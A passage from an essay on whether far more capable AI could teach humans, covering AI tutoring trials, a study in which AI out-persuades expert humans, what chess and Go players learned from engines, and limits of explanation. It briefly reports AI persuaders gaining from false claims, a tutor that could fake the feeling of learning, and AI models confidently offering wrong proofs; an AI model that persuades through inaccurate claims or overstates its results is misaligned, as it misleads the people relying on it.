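| Cost per point | $3.79 | $13.38 |

The human tutor is now only about 3.5 times as expensive as the AI tutor. This weakens the argument that a cheap tutor of ordinary ability brings most of the possible gain. When a tutor costs almost nothing, nearly all the cost of learning is the value of the learner's time, and the only way to reduce it is to teach more in each hour. A tutor that doubled the gain would be worth about $20 an hour to this student.

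### Other comparisons with people

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial of an AI tutor by Google and the British teaching platform Eedi, in which 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through short units of mathematics in class. A pupil who got the first question of a unit wrong received either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. Some chats were with a human tutor. In the others, LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each message, and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it before the pupil saw it.

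| Share of pupils who | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The second row is the better measure of learning, because pupils answered questions on a new topic without help. If we take the figures at face value, pupils scored 4.5 points higher with human tutors than with a hint, and 10 points higher with LearnLM and a supervisor than with a hint. But the 5.5-point gap between the two kinds of tutoring is uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4. The gap is about 0.11 SD, the unit used in other trials.

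Even this gap can't be credited to the AI alone. Supervisors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with at most two characters changed. The most common reason for larger changes was that LearnLM had kept asking questions for too long. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to move on, while LearnLM kept asking them why it was right. Without supervision, it might have annoyed them into giving up. LearnLM also didn't have to diagnose pupils' misunderstandings, which human tutors do badly, because Eedi supplied an explanation of the mistake behind each wrong answer.

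Some of the supervisors said they had learned from the drafts. One, who had previously tried to work out the pupil's misconception herself, picked up the habit of asking why the pupil had chosen an answer. This is a small example of how human teachers can adopt what a machine does better, just as they can adopt a good notation.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) tested an AI tutor in an undergraduate physics course. According to a summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*, students learned more in less time from the tutor than from a class built around active work rather than lectures, and felt more engaged. But the students using the AI tutor had individual attention and could go at their own pace, while a class teacher has to divide her attention among many students. The trial didn't compare the AI with one-on-one human tutors, so it doesn't show whether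 the AI taught better than a person would have.

A newer British trial has a weaker comparison. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports on Medly, an AI tutor for science GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils with Medly scored 0.33 SD higher on a later test than pupils who revised in their usual way. But 28% of the Medly group and 33% of the comparison group never took that test. The comparison is biased if the pupils who dropped out of one group worked harder than those who dropped out of the other.

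Human tutors can still add something to AI tutoring. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) found that students improved more on a standardised test with both AI tutoring and remote human tutors than with AI tutoring alone. The human tutors may have helped more by keeping students working than by explaining things better.

### Better problems from the same tutor

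Unlike these trials, which all change the tutor, the Taiwanese Python course kept the same tutor and changed only how practice problems were chosen. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the program that chose them, which had an explicit learner model. It estimated each student's initial level in the current topic, how fast she improved, and the highest level she would reach if she solved every problem. After each problem, a language model used her code and her chat with the tutor to assess how many of her attempts were serious and how useful her questions were. The program then updated its estimates, simulated many possible sequences of problems, and gave her the first problem of the most promising one.

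The language model mattered because whether a beginner's program is right or wrong shows little about what she has learned. Her first attempt nearly always fails, often because of a missing bracket. Older software would rate her as having learned nothing, but a language model can read her code and distinguish a typing error from a misunderstanding.

Students whose problems came from this program scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam without AI than students who got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. Since everyone had the same chatbot and lectures, the difference must have come from better decisions about what to practise. This supports the optimists' claim that these decisions can be improved. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the detailed learner model, because no group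 had a simpler program that also adjusted the difficulty.

The gain came mostly from extra work. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but The Hechinger Report says that students with the adaptive sequence practised for about an hour in each part of the course, and the others for half an hour or less. When Chung and colleagues accounted for time and number of attempts, almost none of the gain remained. The analysis isn't conclusive, because students who spend longer may differ in other ways. But if it is right, the program didn't teach more per hour, so this trial is no evidence of a return to intelligence, which has to be measured with time held fixed.

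It is better evidence that a teacher's decisions can make people want to work. These students practised for longer when the difficulty suited them, though nobody told them to. But they had volunteered for a course that could help them get into college, so the program might do less for a pupil who doesn't want to be there.

### Why AI may persuade better than it teaches

AI has clearly outdone human experts at persuasion, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a human or an AI that argued for it. The table gives the average change in agreement relative to a control group that chatted about something unrelated.

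| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 14 points |

The AI did better than any human group, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for that charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

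Most of this advantage seems to come from the AI's speed rather than its intelligence. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it only matched the coached debaters. Across all the human and AI groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. The total number of claims predicted success better than the number of accurate claims, so persuaders apparently benefited from their false claims too.

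A flood of claims can change a belief because the listener needs only one that convinces her. This is one of several explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues mention for their result. Suppose that each claim has a 3% chance of being the one. Then

chance of persuading her = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

where n is the number of claims. Twelve claims persuade her 31% of the time and 37 claims 68% of the time, though the claims themselves are no better. A pupil who wants to solve equations can't learn this way, because she needs every step of the method. If there are five steps and she grasps each with probability q, then

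chance of learning the method = q⁵

Thirty-seven facts about equations won't help a student who still doesn't understand the third step of solving one, and they may make things worse by overloading her working memory. She also has to practise, which a listener doesn't need to do to change her mind.

On this account, teaching depends less than persuasion does on how much the teacher can say, and more on how well the pupil understands each part. That gives optimists some hope, because small improvements in each step compound. If a better explanation raises the chance of learning each step from 80% to 90%, the chance of learning all five steps rises from 33% to 59%. The AI tutors that taught for the GRE didn't clearly produce a gain like this, but they had only an hour, and nobody measured which steps their students had missed.

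The medium may also explain part of the difference between the two results. Debaters had to type, at about 34 words a minute, and couldn't paste in prepared text. The human GRE tutors talked on video calls, and people speak several times faster than that. Some of the AI's advantage in persuasion may therefore come from its opponents having to type. Human tutors also had to type in the Eedi trial, the one in which AI help seemed to improve on human tutoring. One uncertain result can't settle whether the medium made a difference, but a fair comparison of teaching would let both sides speak or make both type.

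Most of the persuasion also faded. Among people the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. People who heard more inaccurate claims were as likely to feel they had learned a lot as those who heard more accurate ones. A tutor that tried to maximise this feeling could succeed by saying a great deal very quickly, even if its pupils learned nothing.

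## What experts have learned from chess and Go programs that outplay them

The stronger AI tutors in the GRE trial had little extra knowledge to pass on, but chess and Go programs play far better than any human, and professionals have studied with them for years. If much greater skill were enough to make a good teacher, those professionals should have improved enormously.

Elo ratings, which both games use, show how large the gap is. They predict results from the difference D between two players' ratings:

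weaker player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, give Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, a rating of 2,851 and the program Stockfish a rating of over 3,550. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, Carlsen could expect less than 1.8 points from 100 games against Stockfish, or about three draws and no wins. In Go, no human has passed a rating of 3,900, according to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, while DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The best human could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. These figures are rough because programs earn their ratings mostly by playing other programs.

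Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11, so there was plenty left for a stronger player to teach human experts.

### Finding an idea that humans don't have

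Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to teach humans ideas found only in a machine. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they searched AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely by playing against itself, for new ideas without knowing in advance what they would be.

When AlphaZero examines a position, each layer of its neural network turns the position into a list of numbers, z. One layer that Schut and colleagues studied produces 16,384 numbers. They represent a concept as a second list, v, which gives each number in z a weight. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the position shows the concept.

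To find v, they used the way AlphaZero plans. It explores many possible continuations and prefers one of them. A concept that explains this preference should be more present in the continuation it chose than in those it rejected. So they looked for the v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ comes from the chosen continuation and z⁻ from a rejected one. Minimising the total makes most of the weights zero, which keeps the concept simple. (The method also has to exclude a v made entirely of zeros, which would pass trivially.) Some plans work by preventing something, and for those the inequality runs the other way. They searched in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, since the stronger version had probably learned something there that the weaker one hadn't.

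This produces a great many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

- *Can another network learn it?* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. It had to improve more than it did when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
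- *Is it new to humans?* They tried to rebuild each v from patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns always fitted it better. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved the network's play on a concept as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training would have.

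A concept that passes the second filter is rare in human games, but humans may still have thought of it. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without human games. Schut and colleagues say that the new concepts often combine known ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play.

### Four grandmasters

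Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four, with four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), lists two hours for each test and one hour for studying.

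In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on another square, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. If the pawn had not advanced, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

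| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The correct answer was the move AlphaZero played, so AlphaZero would score 100% by definition. The grandmasters closed about 29% of the gap to that score in an hour of study, which is remarkable for people who had already spent most of their lives on the game.

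The evidence is thin, though. The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles out of four per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles with that mix of results implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The true average gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles.

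The study also had no control group. After seeing a dozen solutions in which the natural move was wrong, a strong player may start to distrust natural moves, and this alone would help on the final test. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think that players this strong look for surprising moves anyway. However, training their network on one concept also improved its play in random positions, which gives some reason for doubt. A better experiment would teach two groups different concepts and test both groups on all of them. If the players had learned the specific concepts, each group would do better on the ones it was taught.

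The grandmasters never received an explanation in words, or even a name for the concept. They had to work out what the positions had in common from four examples, much like the learners in Goldman and Kearns's theory. World champions are probably better at this than anyone else, and Schut and colleagues suspect that other players would need a different kind of teaching. The experiment suggests that humans can learn some of a machine's new knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how much an ordinary club player could learn.

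### What happened to everyone else

Chess players learned from computers long before AlphaZero. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) studied the chess computers of the 1970s and 1980s, which were much weaker than top players. Western players could buy them, but Soviet players could not because of a microchip shortage (INSEAD Knowledge). Using data on over 20,000 players, they found that access to a computer improved people's play because it replaced human training partners, who were scarce. This supports the availability view, since even a machine of modest ability helped players who had nobody to play against.

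By the late 1990s chess programs rivalled the best humans, and by 2006 the best commercial program had a rating as high as any human has ever reached. Bilalić and colleagues followed the world's top 20 players from 1985 to 2021, along with the top 20 under 20 years old and the top 20 over 65. They compared 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents with the moves Stockfish would have chosen. They needed to score the moves because Elo ratings only compare players with one another, so nobody's rating rises if everyone learns equally from a program.

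The top chess players improved from the late 1990s until the early 2010s and then levelled off. The best young players improved sharply in the late 1990s. From 2018, players could use programs built on neural networks like AlphaZero's, but these had no significant effect on the quality of the best players' moves. Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him a very different player in style, so the programs may have changed how he played without making his moves measurably better.

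The record for the youngest grandmaster follows a similar pattern. Bobby Fischer set it in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and it stood until 1991. By 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months, and it was 12 years and 4 months when Bilalić and colleagues wrote. So nearly all the fall came before programs had clearly overtaken the best humans. The record may have barely moved since because a child can't start much earlier than the current prodigies do. Still, young players seem to have gained more from having a strong program and a large library of games at home than from programs becoming superhuman. The internet and game databases spread at about the same time, so we can't credit all the improvement to chess programs.

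Superhuman programs became available to Go professionals much later than to chess players, and quite suddenly. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate each move's chance of winning, and compared the professionals' moves with the program's own choices. Professionals made significantly better decisions after such programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before, and these became associated with better play.

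Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves and found a similar improvement around the time a strong Go program became publicly available. Players made fewer and smaller errors. According to Bilalić and colleagues' summary, the quality of play was fairly stable until early 2017, then rose by over half a percentage point in a year, and the gain levelled off at two percentage points within two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

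The program itself seems to have caused much of this improvement. Bilalić and colleagues describe a comparison in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but that would not explain why the other players improved just when the programs appeared.

Results from the two games suggest diminishing returns, at least for learning from a machine that only plays. Go professionals improved when they gained access to a program far stronger than they were. Chess professionals already had such programs, and Bilalić and colleagues detected no further improvement when even stronger neural-network programs arrived. But their data end in 2021, only three years after those programs became available. Players may also have improved without their moves looking more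 accurate, because better opponents create harder positions.

### Memorised moves or better judgement

A professional can copy a program's opening moves without understanding them. In Go, players improved most early in the game, and their moves came closer to the program's suggestions. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise in this agreement since 2017 and suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found that AI advanced knowledge of Go while reducing diversity. Diversity could fall even as players tried more new moves, as Shin and colleagues found, if professionals replaced their various old openings with the same few new ones.

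Copying a program's moves stops working fairly soon, because the number of positions to memorise grows fast. If an opponent has three reasonable replies at each turn, a player needs to know 59,049 different sequences to be ready for ten replies, and over 14 million for fifteen. Improvement late in the game must therefore come mostly from something more general than memory. Choi and colleagues suggest that the early gains were also larger because players are most uncertain at the start of a game, and so have most to learn from a program there.

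The chess data exclude the first ten moves of each game, so the improvement up to the early 2010s doesn't come just from memorised openings. Some of it may still be memory, since professionals often prepare well beyond move ten. Schut and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of transfer because the grandmasters had never seen the final puzzles, which makes it much easier to separate judgement from memory. But it had only four players, while the studies of whole populations cover millions of moves.

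### Skill at playing and skill at teaching

A standard chess program shows a player the strongest move, a score for the position and a likely continuation. It has no model of the learner, so it gives a beginner and a grandmaster the same answer, even though the strongest move isn't always the best one to recommend to a human.

Consider two moves. The program's favourite wins 90% of the time if the player finds all five difficult moves that must follow it, and 20% of the time otherwise. A simpler move wins 70% of the time and needs no special care. If the player has an 80% chance of finding each difficult move, then

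chance of winning with the favourite = 0.8⁵ × 90% + (1 − 0.8⁵) × 20% = 43%

So this player should choose the simpler move. A program that assumes perfect play afterwards would advise against it, an error similar to the expert blind spot. A good coach would recommend the simpler move today and perhaps teach the five difficult ones over the next month.

Gaessler and Piezunka found that people who trained with early chess computers didn't learn to exploit typically human mistakes, because the computers didn't make them. The programs were still good practice for chess in general.

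For these reasons, players might learn far more from a program that tried to teach than the modest gains in chess and Go suggest. Schut and colleagues propose letting players try their own move against AlphaZero and see how it replies, to find out why their idea fails. Other researchers have begun to build language models, such as ChessGPT, that can discuss chess moves in words. But a language model could mislead players by inventing a plausible reason unrelated to why a move works. Schut and colleagues left explanations out partly to avoid this. To measure how much explanations help, researchers could give two groups of players the same puzzles, solutions and study time, add explanations for only one group, and test both on new positions.

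Pessimists can reply that top players already have something close to a superhuman teacher, because a program finds the move and a human coach who knows the player well explains it. If the best players have stopped improving even with this help, better explanations may not add much.

But a coach can only explain what he understands, and the program's output doesn't include the reasons for its moves. He has to guess them from the continuations, as the four grandmasters did. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, the plan depends on whether Black's pawn has advanced one square. The grandmaster had to discover this from a list of moves, but a teacher who understood the idea could have told him in a sentence.

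## Whether some knowledge cannot be explained to a human

The queen sacrifice that a grandmaster had to work out from AlphaZero's moves can be explained in one sentence, using ideas that every strong player knows. But a far more intelligent agent might also know things that it could never explain to a human, however well it taught. How much new knowledge it could pass on depends partly on how much of its knowledge is impossible to explain to humans.

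### The claim that people can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argued in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that has an explanation. The online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes the main passage. Deutsch was answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that Rees must mean one of two things.

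- *Our brains are too slow or hold too little.* Then computers, or just pencil and paper, can make up the difference. Brains and computers are both universal, which means that with enough time and memory each can run any program that the other can.
- *Our brains lack some quality that no amount of speed or memory could replace.* Deutsch thinks this amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, and he compares it to believing in the supernatural.

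A person can run a program without understanding it, which is a problem for the first reply. With enough paper, she could carry out every step of a chess program by hand. At one step a second, a move that takes a billion steps would take her about 32 years. Her moves would beat Magnus Carlsen, but she wouldn't know why they were good. Several people in the discussion made similar objections. A defender answered that Deutsch doesn't equate understanding with computation, because he treats the ability to explain as something more. But if so, the universality of computers doesn't show that people can understand everything, and the argument needs other support.

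The second reply has a similar gap. Electrons aren't supernatural, yet a dog can't understand them. Deutsch can reply that humans create explanations while dogs don't create them at all, and that a mind that can do so has no further threshold to cross. He may be right, but this is what Rees doubts. Rees's chimpanzee is weak evidence too. It can't read a newspaper either, so its failure to understand quantum theory is little guide to whether a creature with language and mathematics could understand a harder subject.

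In the interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel said that over a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a literacy survey and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence, and he asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, apart from those with brain damage, but they would have to want to, and they might first have to learn a whole culture of logic and science. He mentioned an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through the learning. The condition that people must want to learn makes his claim hard to test, because one can always blame a failure on not wanting it enough.

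### Whether "given enough time" concedes the point

Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit us. He told Patel that we couldn't solve some problems within the age of the universe, and that we could overcome the limits of our brains by adding hardware. But the learner considered here has an unaltered brain and one lifetime. If she studies for 2,000 hours a year for 50 years, she has 100,000 hours, so she couldn't finish an explanation that takes 200,000 hours, even if she could follow any single page of it.

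Some proofs are already uncomfortably long. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its AI agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it in steps so small that a computer can check each one. The result had some 13 million lines. A person reading one line every 10 seconds would need about 36,000 hours, or 18 years of full-time work. They could finish within one career but might still be unable to say why the theorem is true.

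How long an idea takes to explain also depends on who explains it and to whom. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston wrote that experts in the same small field can often explain the solution to an important problem to each other in minutes. A talk on it takes an hour, and the paper takes hours or days to read. In conversation, they can draw, gesture and stop at whatever the listener finds hard. Thurston could explain parts of one of his own proofs to topologists in two minutes, while experts in analysis needed an hour's lecture before they could begin to follow.

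Even if Deutsch is right, a great deal could be too hard for humans to learn in practice. A better teacher might make much of it learnable by finding a shorter way to teach it, but his argument doesn't show how much shorter that could be. Writing things down doesn't remove the problem, because it doesn't enlarge the reader's working memory.

### Minds that are closed to some truths

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some truths are beyond human understanding. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. His main example is how a brain produces consciousness. He believes that a natural, scientific answer exists but that humans can't grasp it, much as a dog can't grasp the properties of electrons. He argues that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws that combine the parts, and that consciousness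 doesn't seem to be built out of brain cells in that way. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which we haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which minds like ours can never solve.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) reply that McGinn confuses having a true theory with feeling that one understands it, though people can have either without the other.

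| Do people have the true theory? | Do they grasp the theory they have? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The heart pumps blood around the body |
| Yes | No | Perhaps quantum mechanics |
| No | Yes | The sun goes round the earth |
| No | No | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |

Physicists can't picture a particle in two places at once, but they can write down Schrödinger's equation and predict what particles will do. Mathematicians can likewise calculate with infinity even if they struggle to imagine endless space. Vlerick and Boudry conclude that McGinn's bafflement about consciousness doesn't show that scientists will never find the true theory of it. They acknowledge that this refutes his argument but not his conclusion, since humans may still be unable to understand some things.

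Their examples are all theories that humans discovered, so humans could at least write them down. A far more intelligent agent might have theories that we can't even state. And a physicist who can use an equation but has no sense of why it holds has only part of what a good explanation should give her. For teaching, the most useful point in their reply is that the feeling of grasping something can change. They quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who notes that two ideas schoolchildren now accept, that the earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill, once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does today.

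McGinn's case also rests largely on our failure to find an answer, and finding an answer is usually much harder than following one. Millions of people have learned calculus, though few could have invented it. Philosophers have made little progress on consciousness, but that is weak evidence that nobody could teach them the solution. The dispute also leaves out lack of time, the limit that matters most to a teacher, because closure, as Vlerick and Boudry define it, has to hold in principle.

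### Truths with no short explanation

Some truths may have no explanation that anyone, however intelligent, could grasp. Chess endgame tables are the clearest example. They give the result of perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces, including the kings. Programmers made them by having a computer work backwards, listing every checkmate, then every position from which a player can force checkmate in one move, and so on. In one seven-piece position, White can force a win, but it takes 549 moves.

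A coach can explain a win in three moves by pointing out that a knight attacks the king and queen at once. The only explanation for the 549-move win may be that each of an enormous number of defences fails. A more intelligent agent might have searched further than we have without understanding the win any better. In that case, its inability to explain the win would not be evidence about its teaching ability or its pupils' limits.

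But people can give up on such truths too soon. For over a century, chess experts thought that a knight could usually draw against two bishops. In the 1980s, endgame tables showed that the bishops normally win, although it can take 66 moves to capture the knight or reach a won position. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote books that give practical advice based on such tables. The advice doesn't reproduce perfect play, but a player who follows it will win more often.

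Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a counting argument to show that some decisions have no short explanation. Suppose an agent has answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and there are far fewer descriptions that are noticeably shorter than 1,000 bits. If we want to save at least 11 bits, or about 1% of the length, then

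share of answer sets with a description that short < 2⁹⁹⁰ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 1 in 1,024

Almost every possible set of answers is random noise, which cannot be described more briefly than by listing the answers. An agent that makes good decisions must be responding to patterns in the world, and those patterns make a shorter description possible.

Length is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. The endgame tables fill many hard disks, but a computer could rebuild them from a page or two giving the rules of chess and the method of working backwards. Someone who read those pages would still have no idea why a particular position is won.

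### When a simplified account is enough

Yampolskiy's main argument is that an explanation of a complex system can't be both fully accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a program that uses 100 facts about an applicant to decide whether to give her a mortgage. If it reports all 100 facts and how it weighed them, she won't learn much. If it mentions only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 that also affected the decision.

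Suppose the program adds up points and approves anyone with a total above zero. A missed payment subtracts 3 points from the applicant's total, a short job history subtracts 2, and each of the other 98 facts adds 0.1. Her total is 9.8 − 5 = 4.8, so she gets the mortgage. An explanation that gave only the two largest factors would lead her to expect a rejection. But it would work well to say that many small advantages outweighed two serious problems. This is also short and leaves out nearly all the detail, yet it explains why she was approved.

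Real systems are often hard to summarise because the effect of one fact depends on others. A hundred facts form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. If most of those combinations matter, there may be no short summary that is faithful to them. When a good summary does exist, finding it takes skill, so a far more intelligent teacher could have a real advantage.

Full accuracy is too strict a standard for understanding. Yampolskiy mentions two explanations adults give children for where babies come from, that a seed from the father joins an egg from the mother and that a stork brings them. Both leave out DNA, but a child who hears about the seed and the egg can work out that she might take after both parents. The stork story doesn't let her work out anything true. A simplified account gives some understanding if the pupil can use it to answer new questions correctly, and more if she also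 knows where it stops working.

A mostly accurate account becomes less reliable when a person has to reason from it in many steps. Suppose that an account gives the right answer to 95% of questions and that its errors are independent. An argument that uses three of those answers will be sound 86% of the time, but one that uses 20 will be sound only 36% of the time. The account might therefore be good enough for a patient who wants to know why her doctor chose a drug, but useless to a chemist who wants to design a better one.

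Yampolskiy also argues that the gap in intelligence would be too wide. He expects that people couldn't understand any concept that requires an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ scores rank people against one another and don't measure how hard an idea is. He also grants that humans could in theory follow a superintelligent machine's explanations if they had infinite time. He and Deutsch therefore both see time and memory as obstacles, and they disagree mainly about how much these matter.

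### Being convinced without understanding

An agent that can't explain something may still be able to prove that it is true. Suppose that Ben tells Ada, who can't distinguish red from green, that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She holds one in each hand and puts them behind her back. There she tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again. Ben has to tell her whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical he could only guess, so

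chance that a cheat survives n rounds = (1/2)ⁿ

After 20 rounds this is 1 in 1,048,576. Ada can be almost certain that the balls differ, but she doesn't know which one is red or what red looks like. She can't even be sure that Ben is going by colour, because a tiny scratch on one ball would also let him tell them apart.

Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, because the checker becomes convinced by asking unpredictable questions. It is also a zero-knowledge proof, in which the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true. Ada learned nothing else from Ben's correct answers because she always knew whether she had swapped the balls and could have written those answers down herself.

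Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a powerful enough prover can use an interactive proof to convince a much weaker checker of the answer to any question that a computer could settle with a moderate amount of memory. This holds even if the computer would need longer than the age of the universe. Such questions include which player can force a win in many board games. So a far more intelligent agent might convince us of many things that we couldn't have worked out ourselves, without our understanding them.

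Philosophers disagree about whether a person can acquire understanding just by being told something. Duncan Pritchard (2009), in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value*, gives the example of a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows the cause, but he doesn't know how wiring could start a fire, so Pritchard thinks he doesn't understand why it happened. Alison Hills (2016), in *Understanding Why*, holds that understanding requires abilities that a person can't get just by being told something, such as putting the explanation in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Kenneth Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, replies that some understanding is easy enough to get from testimony. If the boy had already known that electricity produces heat and that heat can start fires, his father's remark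 might have been enough for him to understand why the house burned down.

This disagreement is partly about how much the listener already knows and can do. A sentence can complete a pupil's understanding if she already has nearly everything she needs. Otherwise, the teacher has to build up the missing knowledge and abilities first, which takes time.

Mathematicians distinguish between a proof that convinces and one that explains. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map, many colleagues were unhappy. Thurston thought that few of them seriously doubted the result, and that they wanted a proof they could understand. He used the derivative, the basic idea of calculus, to show how much understanding involves. One can think of it as the slope of a curve, as a speed, as a rule for manipulating symbols and in several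 other ways, and he remembered working to learn each one and relate it to the others.

His own early career shows what can happen when a mathematician gives answers without enough explanation. He quickly proved several major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a few years most people had left the subject, although plenty of interesting questions remained. He thought this was partly because his papers were so hard to read that they discouraged newcomers, and partly because others wanted to understand and prove things themselves. When he moved to another subject, he sent about 1,200 people informal notes in which he tried to convey how he thought. Readers called the notes inspiring, but said that a seminar could spend three weeks working out the details of one section.

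Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that Thurston was describing the kind of understanding a teacher might want students to have. They warned that a mathematician with his extraordinary ability shouldn't assume informal explanations would be enough for everyone else. A far more intelligent teacher with an expert blind spot could make the same mistake.

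### What mathematicians made of AI-written proofs in 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to produce research mathematics faster than people could read it, though much of it was wrong at first. In February, a group of mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently gave proofs for all ten, but that only two survived expert review. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) jokes that language models have learned "all too well" the human habit of proving things by authority and citation.

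On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results came with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, which leaves more than 200 without one. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

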